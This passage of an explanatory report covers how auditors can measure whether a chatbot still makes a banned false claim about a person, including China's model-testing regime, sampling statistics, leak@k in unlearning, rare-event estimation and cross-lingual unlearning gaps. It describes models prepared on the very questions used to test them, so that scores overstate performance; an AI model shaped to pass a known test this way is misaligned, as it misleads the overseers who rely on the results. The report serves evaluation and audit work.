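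In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that anyone can download. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

Chinese isn't always the most restrictive language, though. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which tested models with questions about political figures, DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. Some of those "refusals" were only statements that the model didn't know the person. Fortune (2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in training data. A model's answers can therefore differ between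 languages even if its company received no order, so an auditor needs to compare it with other models before attributing the difference to an order.

### The hosted chatbot and the downloadable model

Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so outside researchers can compare the bare model with the hosted product.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent 646 politically sensitive prompts in Mandarin to DeepSeek's own servers. In some cases the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". In others the model answered, but its final answer omitted or changed sensitive facts that appeared in its written reasoning. The error message points to a check outside the model, which a downloaded copy would not have.

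But removing the outer check doesn't remove all the restrictions. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 model also censored answers when researchers ran the weights themselves. The researchers then gave QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, 10,030 prompts chosen because R1 had censored them, and counted only 13 clear refusals, mostly about the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Choosing the prompts this way exaggerates the general difference between the two models, and the count leaves out answers that repeat the official line without refusing. The comparison still shows that two Chinese companies can release weights with very different restrictions.

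Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that tests of Kimi also found differences between its online and downloadable versions. An auditor has to test each version the order covers, as with Grok's website and apps.

Other developers who build on Chinese weights have had mixed results in removing the restrictions. *Guided Intelligence*, a report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that they struggled to do so. None of the ten companies whose models the researchers tested was completely free of official Chinese guidance. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model derived from one of DeepSeek's that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs in camps. The original model claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed. The two findings don't contradict each other,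 because a model can give a corrected answer on one subject and still be restricted on others.

### Preparing for the test

Companies seem to prepare far more questions than the standard requires. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator wanted between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer. A larger bank is harder to memorise, but it doesn't help much if the company writes the questions and so knows them in advance.

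Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that help companies train their chatbots for the test. The standard also encourages such preparation. One of its examples of good practice is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. It doesn't tell the company to keep those questions out of the bank for the official assessment. A company could train on all 2,000 questions in the official bank, draw 1,000 of them for the test, and report an excellent score that is little evidence of how the model handles new wordings.

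Recent enforcement suggests that the regulator doesn't rely on the initial test alone. In September 2026 the CAC announced that authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 2,400 websites and apps in a campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Beijing's regulators told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material, and the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and answers. The campaign's figures cover users' posts as well as chatbots' answers, and the announcement gives no violation rates, so they don't show how well models behave after passing the test.

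### Would a pass mark suit a court order?

A fixed standard has advantages for both companies and regulators. The company knows before the test what it has to achieve, whereas xAI and Google have to guess how much testing a German court would consider reasonable. One person can grade 1,000 answers from the first bank and 600 from the refusal banks in about 53 hours, at two minutes each. The same pass marks also apply to every company, which makes it harder for a regulator to treat one more strictly than another.

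The scores are hard to compare because each company writes its own questions. A score of 91 percent on difficult questions may be better than 97 percent on easy ones. A regulator could solve this by giving every company the same questions, and could keep some of them secret to make it harder for companies to train their models for the test.

The pass mark is a greater obstacle. A 10 percent failure rate makes little sense for one specific false claim that the company knows about, though it may be tolerable for deliberately difficult questions about 31 broad risks, especially if filters catch many of the failures before users see them. If an auditor asked "Who is Clara Venn?" 1,000 times and applied the Chinese mark, the unrepaired chatbot, which makes the claim in one of every ten answers, would pass about half the time. A court that borrowed the method would need to set a far lower limit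 for such plain questions, and the number of answers the auditor has to sample depends on that limit.

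## How many answers an auditor must sample

Suppose the company says it has repaired its chatbot, and Clara Venn's lawyer wants to check. The order allows no violations, but no sample can confirm a rate of exactly zero. The two sides therefore agree on a limit they can test with a sample, at most one violation per 1,000 answers about Venn. That is a hundred times stricter than the 10 percent China's standard allows on its risk questions. But a chatbot that gives 200,000 answers about her in a month could still call her a convicted fraudster 200 times without exceeding the limit.

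### The bound after a clean test

If p is the true violation rate and the answers are independent, one answer is clean with probability 1 − p, and n answers in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 percent, 300 answers would all be clean only about 5 percent of the time. An auditor who sees 300 clean answers can therefore rule out rates of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean test is exactly 5 percent:

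(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large samples this is very close to 3 divided by n.

| Clean answers | Upper confidence bound | Violations per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1,990 |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.2 |

A 95 percent confidence level means that if auditors tested many chatbots this way, the bound would be lower than the true rate in at most 5 percent of the tests. An auditor who wants 99 percent confidence needs 4,603 clean answers instead of 2,995 for the 0.1 percent limit.

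Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many answers. The chatbot takes 15 months to give three million answers about Venn, and reading them at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours. Plain sampling can realistically confirm a rate of one in 1,000, or perhaps one in 10,000 with a good automatic grader, but not one in a million.

### When some answers are violations

Suppose three out of 3,000 answers call Venn a convicted fraudster. The measured rate is 0.1 percent, exactly the agreed limit, but the true rate may be higher or lower. The standard tool for this is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For x violations in n answers, its upper end u is the rate at which a result as low as x would have a probability of only 2.5 percent. Its lower end l is the rate at which a result as high as x would have that probability:

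Σ C(n, k) · uᵏ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k = 0 to x

Σ C(n, k) · lᵏ · (1 − l)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k = x to n

For three violations in 3,000 answers, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 percent, or roughly 40 to 580 violations a month. This result doesn't show whether the company meets the limit, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

The parties should agree beforehand whether to use a one-sided or two-sided interval. The two-sided interval, which Nazeri and colleagues use, splits the 5 percent risk of error between the two ends, so 300 clean answers give an upper bound of 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent. A company that only has to show its rate is low enough can put the whole 5 percent on the upper end. With this one-sided interval, one violation in 3,000 answers raises the upper bound from 0.10 to 0.16 percent, three raise it to 0.26 percent, and ten raise it to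 0.56 percent.

Good chatbots often fail a test that allows no violations. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.02 percent, one-fifth of the limit, has only a 55 percent chance of giving 2,995 answers without a violation. A test of about 7,750 answers that allows up to three violations gives Venn the same protection, and the same chatbot would pass it 93 percent of the time. A company that is confident in its repair should be willing to pay for the longer test.

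### Why 3,000 answers can count as 194

The formulas assume that the auditor draws a new question from the question population for every answer and asks it once, in a new conversation. Many testers instead write 100 questions and ask each one 30 times. That also produces 3,000 answers, but they contain much less information. Suppose one question in 100 always leads the model to make the claim about Venn and the others never do. A random set of 100 questions has a 37 percent chance of including none of the questions that produce the claim, and repeating the set 30 times doesn't reduce that chance.

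Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. With m questions, r answers to each, and a correlation ρ between answers to the same question, it is

m · r / (1 + (r − 1) · ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 answers count as 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194, independent answers. If all of them are clean, the bound is about 1.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If ρ were 1, each question would always get the same result, and the 3,000 answers would count as 100. The formula is only an approximation for rare violations, and the auditor rarely knows ρ in advance, so using 3,000 different questions is safer.

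The same problem arises when testers use several variants of one question. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study how to check what a document search has missed, including when a document's wording changes slightly. They pick one variant of each document at random, which keeps the Clopper-Pearson calculation exact. With 300 documents, no failures and 97.5 percent confidence, their upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2 percent. Averaging over all the variants and applying a general-purpose inequality would leave a margin of 7.8 percentage points. An auditor can likewise pick one rewording or translation of each question about Venn at random, once it is clear which ones to include.

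Repeating a question is the right method when the parties have set a limit for that question. If they agree that the model may make the claim in at most 1 in 1,000 answers to "Who is Clara Venn?", the auditor can ask that exact question 2,995 times. The result applies only to that question.

A random sample from the whole population has the opposite weakness. In the population described earlier, only 2 percent of questions ask what Venn was convicted of, so 3,000 random questions include about 60 of these. If all 60 answers are clean, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate for such questions is below 4.9 percent. Showing that the rate is lower still requires a separate, larger sample of these questions.

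### Violations the grader misses

If the grader misses one violation in five, it flags violations at a rate of 0.8 · p. The auditor then has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.1 to 0.125 percent. Getting back to 0.1 percent takes 3,744 clean answers instead of 2,995. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also extend their method to imperfect labels, if the auditor knows the minimum share of true cases the grader catches.

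Auditors often have a program grade all the answers and a person read only those it flags. The person can catch false alarms but not missed violations, which are all among the unread answers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove the equivalent result for document searches. A reviewer who checks only the returned documents, even all of them, would see the same thing if every document left out were relevant. Only a sample of the documents left out can put an upper limit on how many relevant ones the search missed.

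Suppose the program flags 30 of 3,000 answers, and a person reads a random 300 of the other 2,970 and finds no violations. The program could still plausibly have missed up to 27 violations, which is 0.9 percent of all the answers. Grading 3,000 answers by machine and checking 300 by hand therefore cannot show that the violation rate is at most 0.1 percent.

An auditor can test the grader with less work by planting known violations among the answers. If the grader catches all 14 planted violations, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 80 percent of such violations. The planted answers have to resemble the ones the chatbot would give, including a bare "Yes" and sentences that only imply a conviction. A grader that catches 14 copies of "Clara Venn was convicted of fraud" may still miss "once she had served her sentence".

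If the statement about the grader and the statement about the chatbot each have a 5 percent risk of being wrong, the combined result has a risk of up to 10 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the auditor can allow 2.5 percent for each. That requires 17 planted violations, all caught by the grader, and about 4,600 clean answers.

### Looking at the results before the end

A bound for a fixed number of answers no longer holds if the tester decides when to stop after seeing the results. Suppose a violation turns up at answer 1,400, and the company asks to continue until the results improve. Each new calculation gives a chatbot that should fail another chance to pass. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple version of this problem for programs that detect AI-written text. If a tester runs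 two independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of error, and counts only the more favorable result, the risk rises to 9.75 percent.

One solution is to plan the looks in advance and divide the risk among them. With five looks that each carry a 1 percent risk, the chatbot passes at the first look with at least 4,603 answers, all of them clean. The tester may not change the shares of risk after seeing results, as Mandap and colleagues point out for their method.

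A sequential test lets the auditor check the result after every answer. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, for each clean answer, and divides it by 10 for each violation. The chatbot passes if the score reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that answer at a violation rate of 0.01 percent, which a good repair might achieve, divided by its probability at the limit of 0.1 percent. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the score does not grow on average, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

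Without violations, the chatbot passes after 3,327 answers, about 11 percent more than in the fixed test. For each violation, the chatbot needs about 2,560 more clean answers to pass. The company can therefore recover from one unlucky violation, but it cannot get a bad chatbot to pass just by testing for longer.

Venn's lawyer may need only one violation to start enforcement, and can stop sampling as soon as one appears. But the lawyer should not then estimate the violation rate as one divided by the number of answers sampled, because that estimate is too high on average.

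### A sampling plan for Clara Venn

The parties can now write down a complete plan. They want violations in at most 0.1 percent of all answers about Venn and at most 1 percent of answers to questions about a conviction. They also want a total risk of error of 5 percent, which they divide among the three parts of the test.

| Part of the test | What it has to show | Risk of error | Result needed |
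|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Catches at least 90% of violations | 1% | 44 planted violations, all caught |
| All questions about Venn | At most 0.1% violations | 2% | 4,345 answers, all clean |
| Questions about a conviction | At most 1% violations | 2% | 433 answers, all clean |

The auditor draws questions at random from recent logs, along with the earlier turns of each conversation, and uses each question once. The auditor runs the test on the public chatbot with its normal settings and records the version and time of every answer. Reading all 4,778 answers would take one person about 160 hours.

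If one of the 4,345 answers is a violation, the company has missed the agreed target. The upper bound on the violation rate is then about 0.15 percent, or 300 violations a month. The auditor reports both the bound and the violating answer, since a court may care more about that answer than about the rate.

The plan also has to cover updates the company makes to the chatbot during the test. If an update arrives after 1,500 clean answers, those answers cannot count toward the new version. An auditor who has to stop there can report a bound of about 0.29 percent for the old version, but has to start again for the new one.

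### Clean at first, but not in 64 draws

If a model gives a forbidden answer 1 percent of the time, a test with greedy decoding will normally miss it. An auditor who samples 64 answers has a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of seeing it at least once.

Reisizadeh and colleagues, who revised their study in 2026, measured this effect in models that had gone through unlearning. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the worst of k answers to the same question:

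leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each score S ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the forgotten information an answer reveals. If the grader only decides yes or no, leak@k is the probability that at least one of k answers reveals the information, averaged over the questions.

The researchers generated 200 answers per question. If c of n answers leak, they estimate the chance of at least one leak in k answers as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain a leak. With two leaks in 200 answers, the estimate for 64 answers is 54 percent. This is higher than the true chance of 47 percent for a model with a 1 percent leak rate, because 200 answers from such a model sometimes contain no leak and give an estimate of zero, yet the estimates are correct on average. For scores between 0 and 1, the researchers repeat the calculation for every possible threshold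 and combine the results. This method is more precise than drawing 64 answers once and taking the worst.

The TOFU benchmark consists of questions about invented authors. The researchers trained a small Llama model on 200 of these authors and then used various unlearning methods to make it forget 20 of them. The table gives leak@k for the 400 questions about those 20 authors, with answers sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary.

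| Model | 1 answer | 64 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 84% | 89% |
| GradDiff | 26% | 79% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 69% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| LoUK | 5% | 48% | 60% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 3% | 4% |
| Reference model, never trained on the 20 authors | 17% | 57% | 62% |

LoUK appears to work if the tester asks each question once, but its model gives the forgotten answer to almost half the questions within 64 attempts. The average for single answers can also hide large changes in how often individual questions leak. The NPO model leaked on 19 percent of the questions with greedy decoding and in 20.5 percent of answers with ordinary sampling. But with sampling, the 81 percent of questions that had not leaked before did so in 10.7 percent of answers on average, while the others leaked less often than before.

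The reference model was never trained on the 20 authors, yet it gave the right answer at least once in 64 attempts for more than half the questions. This complicates the study's claim that almost all unlearning methods fail. Some of the right answers are probably lucky guesses, since there are only so many genres an author could plausibly write in, and the automatic grader may have made mistakes too. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the reference model at 64 answers, so their leaks are not good evidence that the models remember anything. Whether a model guessed or remembered doesn't matter for an order to stop saying something, because the statement that Venn was convicted harms her either way.

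RULE, the researchers' own method, asks the model the same question many times during training, collects the answers that leak, and trains against them. This worked very well on TOFU. But RULE trains on the same 400 questions as the test, so the result shows little about whether the model would leak when asked other questions about the same authors.

The figures also make the correlation of 0.5 in the earlier calculation plausible. From leak@1 and leak@2, which were 0.206 and 0.293 for NPO, an auditor can calculate how strongly answers to the same question resemble each other:

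ρ = (2 · leak@1 − leak@2 − leak@1²) / (leak@1 · (1 − leak@1))

This gives 0.47 for NPO and between 0.3 and 0.5 for most of the other models. Leaks therefore concentrate in certain questions, and testers who repeat a short list of questions can expect an effective sample size of less than half the number of answers they collect.

In the MUSE-News benchmark, the models had to forget BBC news articles. The score measures how many of the correct answer's key words appear. For NPO, it rose from 0.23 with one sampled answer to 0.90 with 64, and for BLUR-NPO from 0.12 to 0.74. Even RULE reached 0.64. In one example, an unlearned model gave the forgotten price of a driving test in only two of 500 answers. A tester who asked 64 times would have had about a 23 percent chance of seeing the price. Correct guesses can raise scores on this benchmark too. One question asks for the new number of bus route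 666 to Hel in Poland, and the reference model also produced the right number, 669, within 64 attempts.

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A model treated with RMU chose correct answers more often as the number of attempts grew. A model treated with NPO stayed at 26 percent correct however often the researchers asked, which is about what guessing among four options achieves. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it more than 90 percent of the time. It wrote gibberish when given no options, yet an auditor who counted only leaks would give it a perfect score.

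Sampling settings strongly affect whether an auditor sees a leak. Many products use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least a set value p. In Venn's example, "awarded" has a probability of 0.6, "called" 0.3 and "convicted" 0.1. A top-p of 0.8 keeps only the first two words, so "convicted" can never appear at that point, but a top-p of 0.95 keeps all three. On TOFU, leaks stayed nearly constant with top-p at 0.2, even at temperature 1 and with many attempts. An auditor who tests through a developer connection with a low top-p may therefore miss a claim that users of the public chatbot still see.

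### Rates too low to sample

For rates of one in a million or less, researchers have tried to get more information from each answer or from the model itself.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that most of the risk comes from a few very bad questions. They therefore estimate the probability p that each test question produces a violation, including questions that have not yet produced one, and track how the highest values grow with the number of questions. In their experiments, −ln p for the worst question followed a power law, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it.

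Suppose the worst question in 100 about Venn has a violation probability p of 0.01 percent, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1 percent. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst question in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.6 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 2 percent. A company could use this method to learn that visible failures are likely after launch, even though a test of 1,000 questions found none.

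When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of models and sizes they tried, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst question were that close, and 34 percent were too low. The method assumes that later questions come from the same population as the test questions. If a newspaper writes about Venn's trial and people start asking new kinds of questions, the forecast no longer applies.

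Nazeri and colleagues instead prove that the rate of harmful answers to one question is at least a certain value. Their program explores possible answers as a tree, in which each branch is a next word with a known probability. Whenever it reaches a text that counts as harmful, it adds that text's probability to a running total. The total can't exceed the true rate, because it includes only some of the possible harmful answers. To find harmful branches quickly, the program compares the model's internal activity with the activity typical of harmful answers.

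In one experiment with a small Llama model, ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers, so the rate could have been anything from zero to about 5 percent. The tree search proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million at one of the settings. Each experiment took about an hour on one NVIDIA H100, a data-center chip. If the same minimum applied to all 200,000 monthly answers about Venn, the company could expect at least one violation about every eight months. That would disprove a claim that the chatbot can never make the banned statement, even if nobody had yet seen it do so. But a low minimum does not show that the rate is low, since the search may have missed most of the harmful branches. The proof also assumes that a harmful text stays harmful however it continues, and that assumption fits defamation badly.

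Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the rate itself with importance sampling. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often and draw answers from the copy. To correct for the change, they weight each answer that contains the event by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. If the original calls Venn a convict with a probability of one in 10 million and the copy does so in one answer out of five, each such answer gets a weight of 5 in 10 million. The other four-fifths of the answers count as zero, so the average over all answers is one in 10 million, the original model's rate.

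The copy may learn only one way of producing the event. It might say "convicted of fraud" constantly but almost never "served her sentence", even though the original model uses both. The estimate will then usually be too low, because the missing answers rarely turn up in the sample. The researchers limit this risk by penalising the copy for moving too far from the original, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove from the weights they observe that nothing is missing.

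The method was tested on 319 events whose true probability could be calculated or estimated separately, mostly the appearance of a particular word in a short text. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 answers to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95 percent of attempts. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 answers for each event, and training takes more computation per answer than sampling. Even with training included, the method needed about 950 times less computation than ordinary sampling.

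For more common events, the training takes more computation than it saves. In a test with a three-word sequence that had a probability of about one in 10,000, the method used more than twice as much computation as ordinary sampling. The models tested, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion), were also small. Nobody has shown that the method works for a false claim with hundreds of possible wordings in a current commercial chatbot.

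| Method | What the auditor gets | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | An upper bound for the question population, at a stated confidence | Questions from outside |
| Jones and colleagues | A forecast for the worst questions at a larger scale | Many repeated answers from outside, or word probabilities, which are much cheaper to use |
| Nazeri and colleagues | A proven minimum rate for one question | Weights and internal activity |
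| Yang and colleagues | An estimated rate for one question | Weights, and permission to train an altered copy |

Venn's lawyer can therefore use only the first two methods without the company's cooperation. A court-appointed expert with access to the weights could use all four, but would be studying the model alone and would have to test any output filter separately.

Methods for estimating very low rates also differ in whether they tend to err high or low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on very small models, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often returned exactly zero because they never found the event, while another tended to estimate too high. The best method depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. An estimate that is too low is the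 worse mistake for Venn, so her auditor should prefer a method that errs high. The company will prefer one that errs low, so the parties should agree on a method before anyone runs the calculation.

### Questions nobody sampled

If the sample contains no violations, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that this version of the chatbot violates the order in at most 0.1 percent of answers to questions from this population. This conclusion does not apply to questions that had no chance of being in the sample.

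Suppose the auditor draws only questions that contain Venn's name, and these make up 97 percent of the conversations in which she could come up. The other 3 percent are questions such as "Which architects have been in trouble with the law?" These could all lead to violations without changing the sample. The bound for all conversations is therefore 0.97 × 0.1 percent plus the whole 3 percent, or about 3.1 percent, which is more than 6,000 violations a month. Even a small sample of the missing questions would improve the bound far more than thousands more questions that name her.

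An auditor can also use logs to put an upper limit on the number of violations among answers the chatbot has already given. If the company hands over all 200,000 answers from last month, the auditor can check a random sample. Ruling out 20 or more violations takes about 27,800 clean answers, and ruling out even one takes 190,000, or 95 percent of the log. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove for the equivalent search problem that no method of choosing what to read avoids this kind of growth, even if it adapts to what the reader has already found. An automatic grader can read the whole log, but then the result depends on which violations the grader misses.

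## The same fact asked in other words and other languages

The sampling plan for Clara Venn draws its 4,345 questions from logs, so it includes few questions in rarely used languages. If 2 percent of them are in Turkish, a violation rate of up to 3.4 percent in Turkish remains plausible even if the auditor finds no violations. A company that repaired its chatbot with English examples could pass the test while the chatbot still tells Turkish speakers that Venn is a convicted fraudster. Under the German same-core rule, an order would probably cover the Turkish version of the claim too.

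Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, call each way of reaching the same information an access path. They propose testing unlearned models at three levels: with the original questions, with rewordings and translations that keep the meaning, and with deliberate attacks. Benchmarks usually test only the original questions. An auditor of Venn's order has to include rewordings and translations, because ordinary users ask such questions without trying to trick the chatbot.

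### Unlearning in one language, testing in 174

In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2026) tested how far unlearning spreads across 174 combinations of language and script. They taught 81 small models facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, with one model for each pairing of 27 languages and three model families (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3). For each model, they also trained a reference model on the same material, leaving out the authors to be forgotten.

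They then applied three unlearning methods to each of the 81 models, always in the language in which the model had learned the facts. SimNPO trains a model to treat the answers it should forget as bad ones. GradDiff increases the model's error on the facts it should forget while keeping it low on the others. RMU disrupts the internal activity that those facts produce in the model.

One method can look better than another just because it ran longer, so the researchers compared methods at the same level of forgetting. They measured the probability that a model gives the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They stopped each run at the first checkpoint where at least 95 percent of the gap in this probability between the taught model and the reference model had closed in the trained language. Then they asked about the same facts in the other 173 combinations.

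Residual access is the share of that gap that remains after unlearning:

R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_taught − p_reference)

Each p is the average probability of the correct answer for one combination of question language and answer language. Suppose the claim about Venn had a probability of 0.80 in Turkish before unlearning and 0.45 after it, and a reference model would give it 0.10. Residual access would be (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 50 percent. Zero means the unlearned model matches the reference model, and 100 percent means the unlearning had no effect. Removal is 100 percent minus residual access.

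| Method | Removal in the trained language | Average removal, only the question in another language | Average removal, question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Residual access in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

An auditor who tested an RMU model only in the trained language would have found the facts completely gone, but in the worst other language, three-quarters of the gap typically remained. The average of 64 percent also obscures this, because it combines languages where almost everything disappeared with others where little did.

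GradDiff's average of 111 percent means the correct answers became less likely than in a model that had never learned them. This can be a sign that the method damaged the model's knowledge in general, so it isn't necessarily a better result.

The worst languages are hard to predict. With RMU, Russian was the worst in 27 of the 70 models compared, and English in ten. With SimNPO, no language was the worst in more than five models. So an auditor cannot rely on a fixed list of difficult languages, or assume that rare languages are the worst.

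An auditor also learns nothing from residual access about languages in which the model never knew the fact. After learning the facts in one language, the models could use them to a meaningful extent in only about half of the other languages, when both the question and the answer were in the language being tested. The ranking of worst languages leaves out the languages in which the models could not do this.

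These percentages describe probabilities, so they don't translate directly into violation rates. In a separate experiment, Skow and colleagues had nine models, each of which had learned the facts in six languages, write out their answers. After unlearning in English alone, 55 percent of the answers about the forgotten authors still gave the fact in full. Unlearning in the best set of three languages reduced this to 20 percent, and unlearning in all six to 14 percent. But the share of gibberish rose from 3 percent to 13 and then 17 percent. If a company simply repeats its repair in every language, its chatbot may therefore make the claim less often but produce more gibberish.

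### Changing the script or the wording

A model trained to forget a fact in one script may still reveal it when asked in another. In one test, researchers trained a model to forget facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers kept in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. For a question about the main genre of an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. Across 16 training runs with two model families, unlearning worked much better when the test used the same script as the training, whichever script that was.

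The spelling of Venn's name also matters. A Russian user may write "Клара Венн", which a repair or a filter built around "Clara Venn" may miss.

Rewording a question within one language seems to matter less. Skow and colleagues prepared 25 types of paraphrase, one of which leaves the question unchanged as a control. After unlearning with SimNPO, they could rank nine of the types in English. They compared pairs of wordings of the same question and counted which one led the model to give the correct answer a higher probability. Wordings that change a modal verb, such as "can" or "could", did so in 68 percent of their comparisons. Moving information into a subordinate clause did so in 59 percent, and changing the type of sentence, for example from a question to a request, in 58 percent. The other six types did so in less than half.

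The top ranking of wordings with modal verbs is weak evidence of a loophole, because it rests on only 28 questions and these wordings won even more often before unlearning, 78 percent of the time. They were apparently easier for the models all along. The other two leading types gained after unlearning, but only by about four percentage points each.

Rewording can still noticeably change the result for a single example. After unlearning, a prompt beginning "Tell me the full name of the author", about an author born in Baku on a certain date, gave the correct answer a probability of 0.827. A reordered question beginning "What is the full name" gave it 0.621. An auditor should test requests as well as questions, but should spend more of the budget on comparing languages, where the gaps are larger.

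### Where forgetting spreads further

In other experiments, unlearning a fact in one language could remove it from the rest, at least on average. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used real events from after the release of the model they tested, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They taught the model facts about these events in ten languages, then used six methods to make it unlearn some of them in one language at a time. The model was supposed to forget Hurricane Helene, for example, but keep what it knew about Hurricane Milton.

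Shao and colleagues scored the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. The taught model scored 0.77 and the reference model 0.21. After unlearning, the average score in the nine other languages was between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the method. Shao and colleagues call this forgetting incomplete because the scores were still higher than in the trained language. But the averages were below the reference model's score, so by that standard the forgetting was complete on average. For SimNPO, residual access is (0.164 − 0.208) / (0.766 − 0.208), or about −8 percent.

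These results probably differ from the Johns Hopkins results partly because the unlearning went further. SimNPO lowered the score in the trained language to 0.15, well below the reference model's, whereas Skow and colleagues stopped each run as soon as it came close to the reference. The models had also learned the facts in all ten languages instead of one.

The wider forgetting also damaged knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. After SimNPO, the score for related facts stayed at 0.78 in the trained language but fell to 0.43 in the others. Some of the apparently successful forgetting in other languages may therefore be a general loss of knowledge. In Venn's case, the chatbot might pass an English test on her buildings but no longer answer questions about them correctly in Thai.

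Unlearning also failed in individual cases that the averages don't show. With a method called GD, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.52 for questions in English, but unlearning in English left only 0.01 for questions in Bengali. Rewording the questions rarely brought facts back, and the scores for three new wordings of each question differed from those for the original by at most 3.7 percentage points.

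Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They built cTOFU by translating TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese and adding versions of the Hindi and Chinese questions in Latin letters. Of the seven unlearning methods they tried between English and Spanish, only their own, UNLEARN, passed the test in the language they had not trained on. After unlearning in English with this method, a Llama 3 model also passed in Italian and in Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in Devanagari.

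A model may fail this test even when it can no longer reveal the forgotten fact. It fails if its behaviour on the forgotten questions differs significantly from a reference model's, so a model that no longer works at all also fails. Gradient ascent, one of the seven methods, reduced Llama 3's measured usefulness to zero and failed by a huge margin, although such a model is unlikely to reveal anything. The results are good evidence that a pass in one language doesn't predict a pass in another, but weaker evidence that the fact was still available wherever a model failed.

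Two of their findings are encouraging for companies. Unlearning in several languages at once improved the result in every language the researchers had left out. Newer models, such as Llama 4, also did better than their predecessors in most comparisons.

### Why forgetting spreads only partly

A model could store a fact separately in each language, or once in a form that all languages share. Unlearning the fact in English would leave a separate Turkish copy untouched, while removing a shared copy would work in every language. The experiments fit a mixture of the two.

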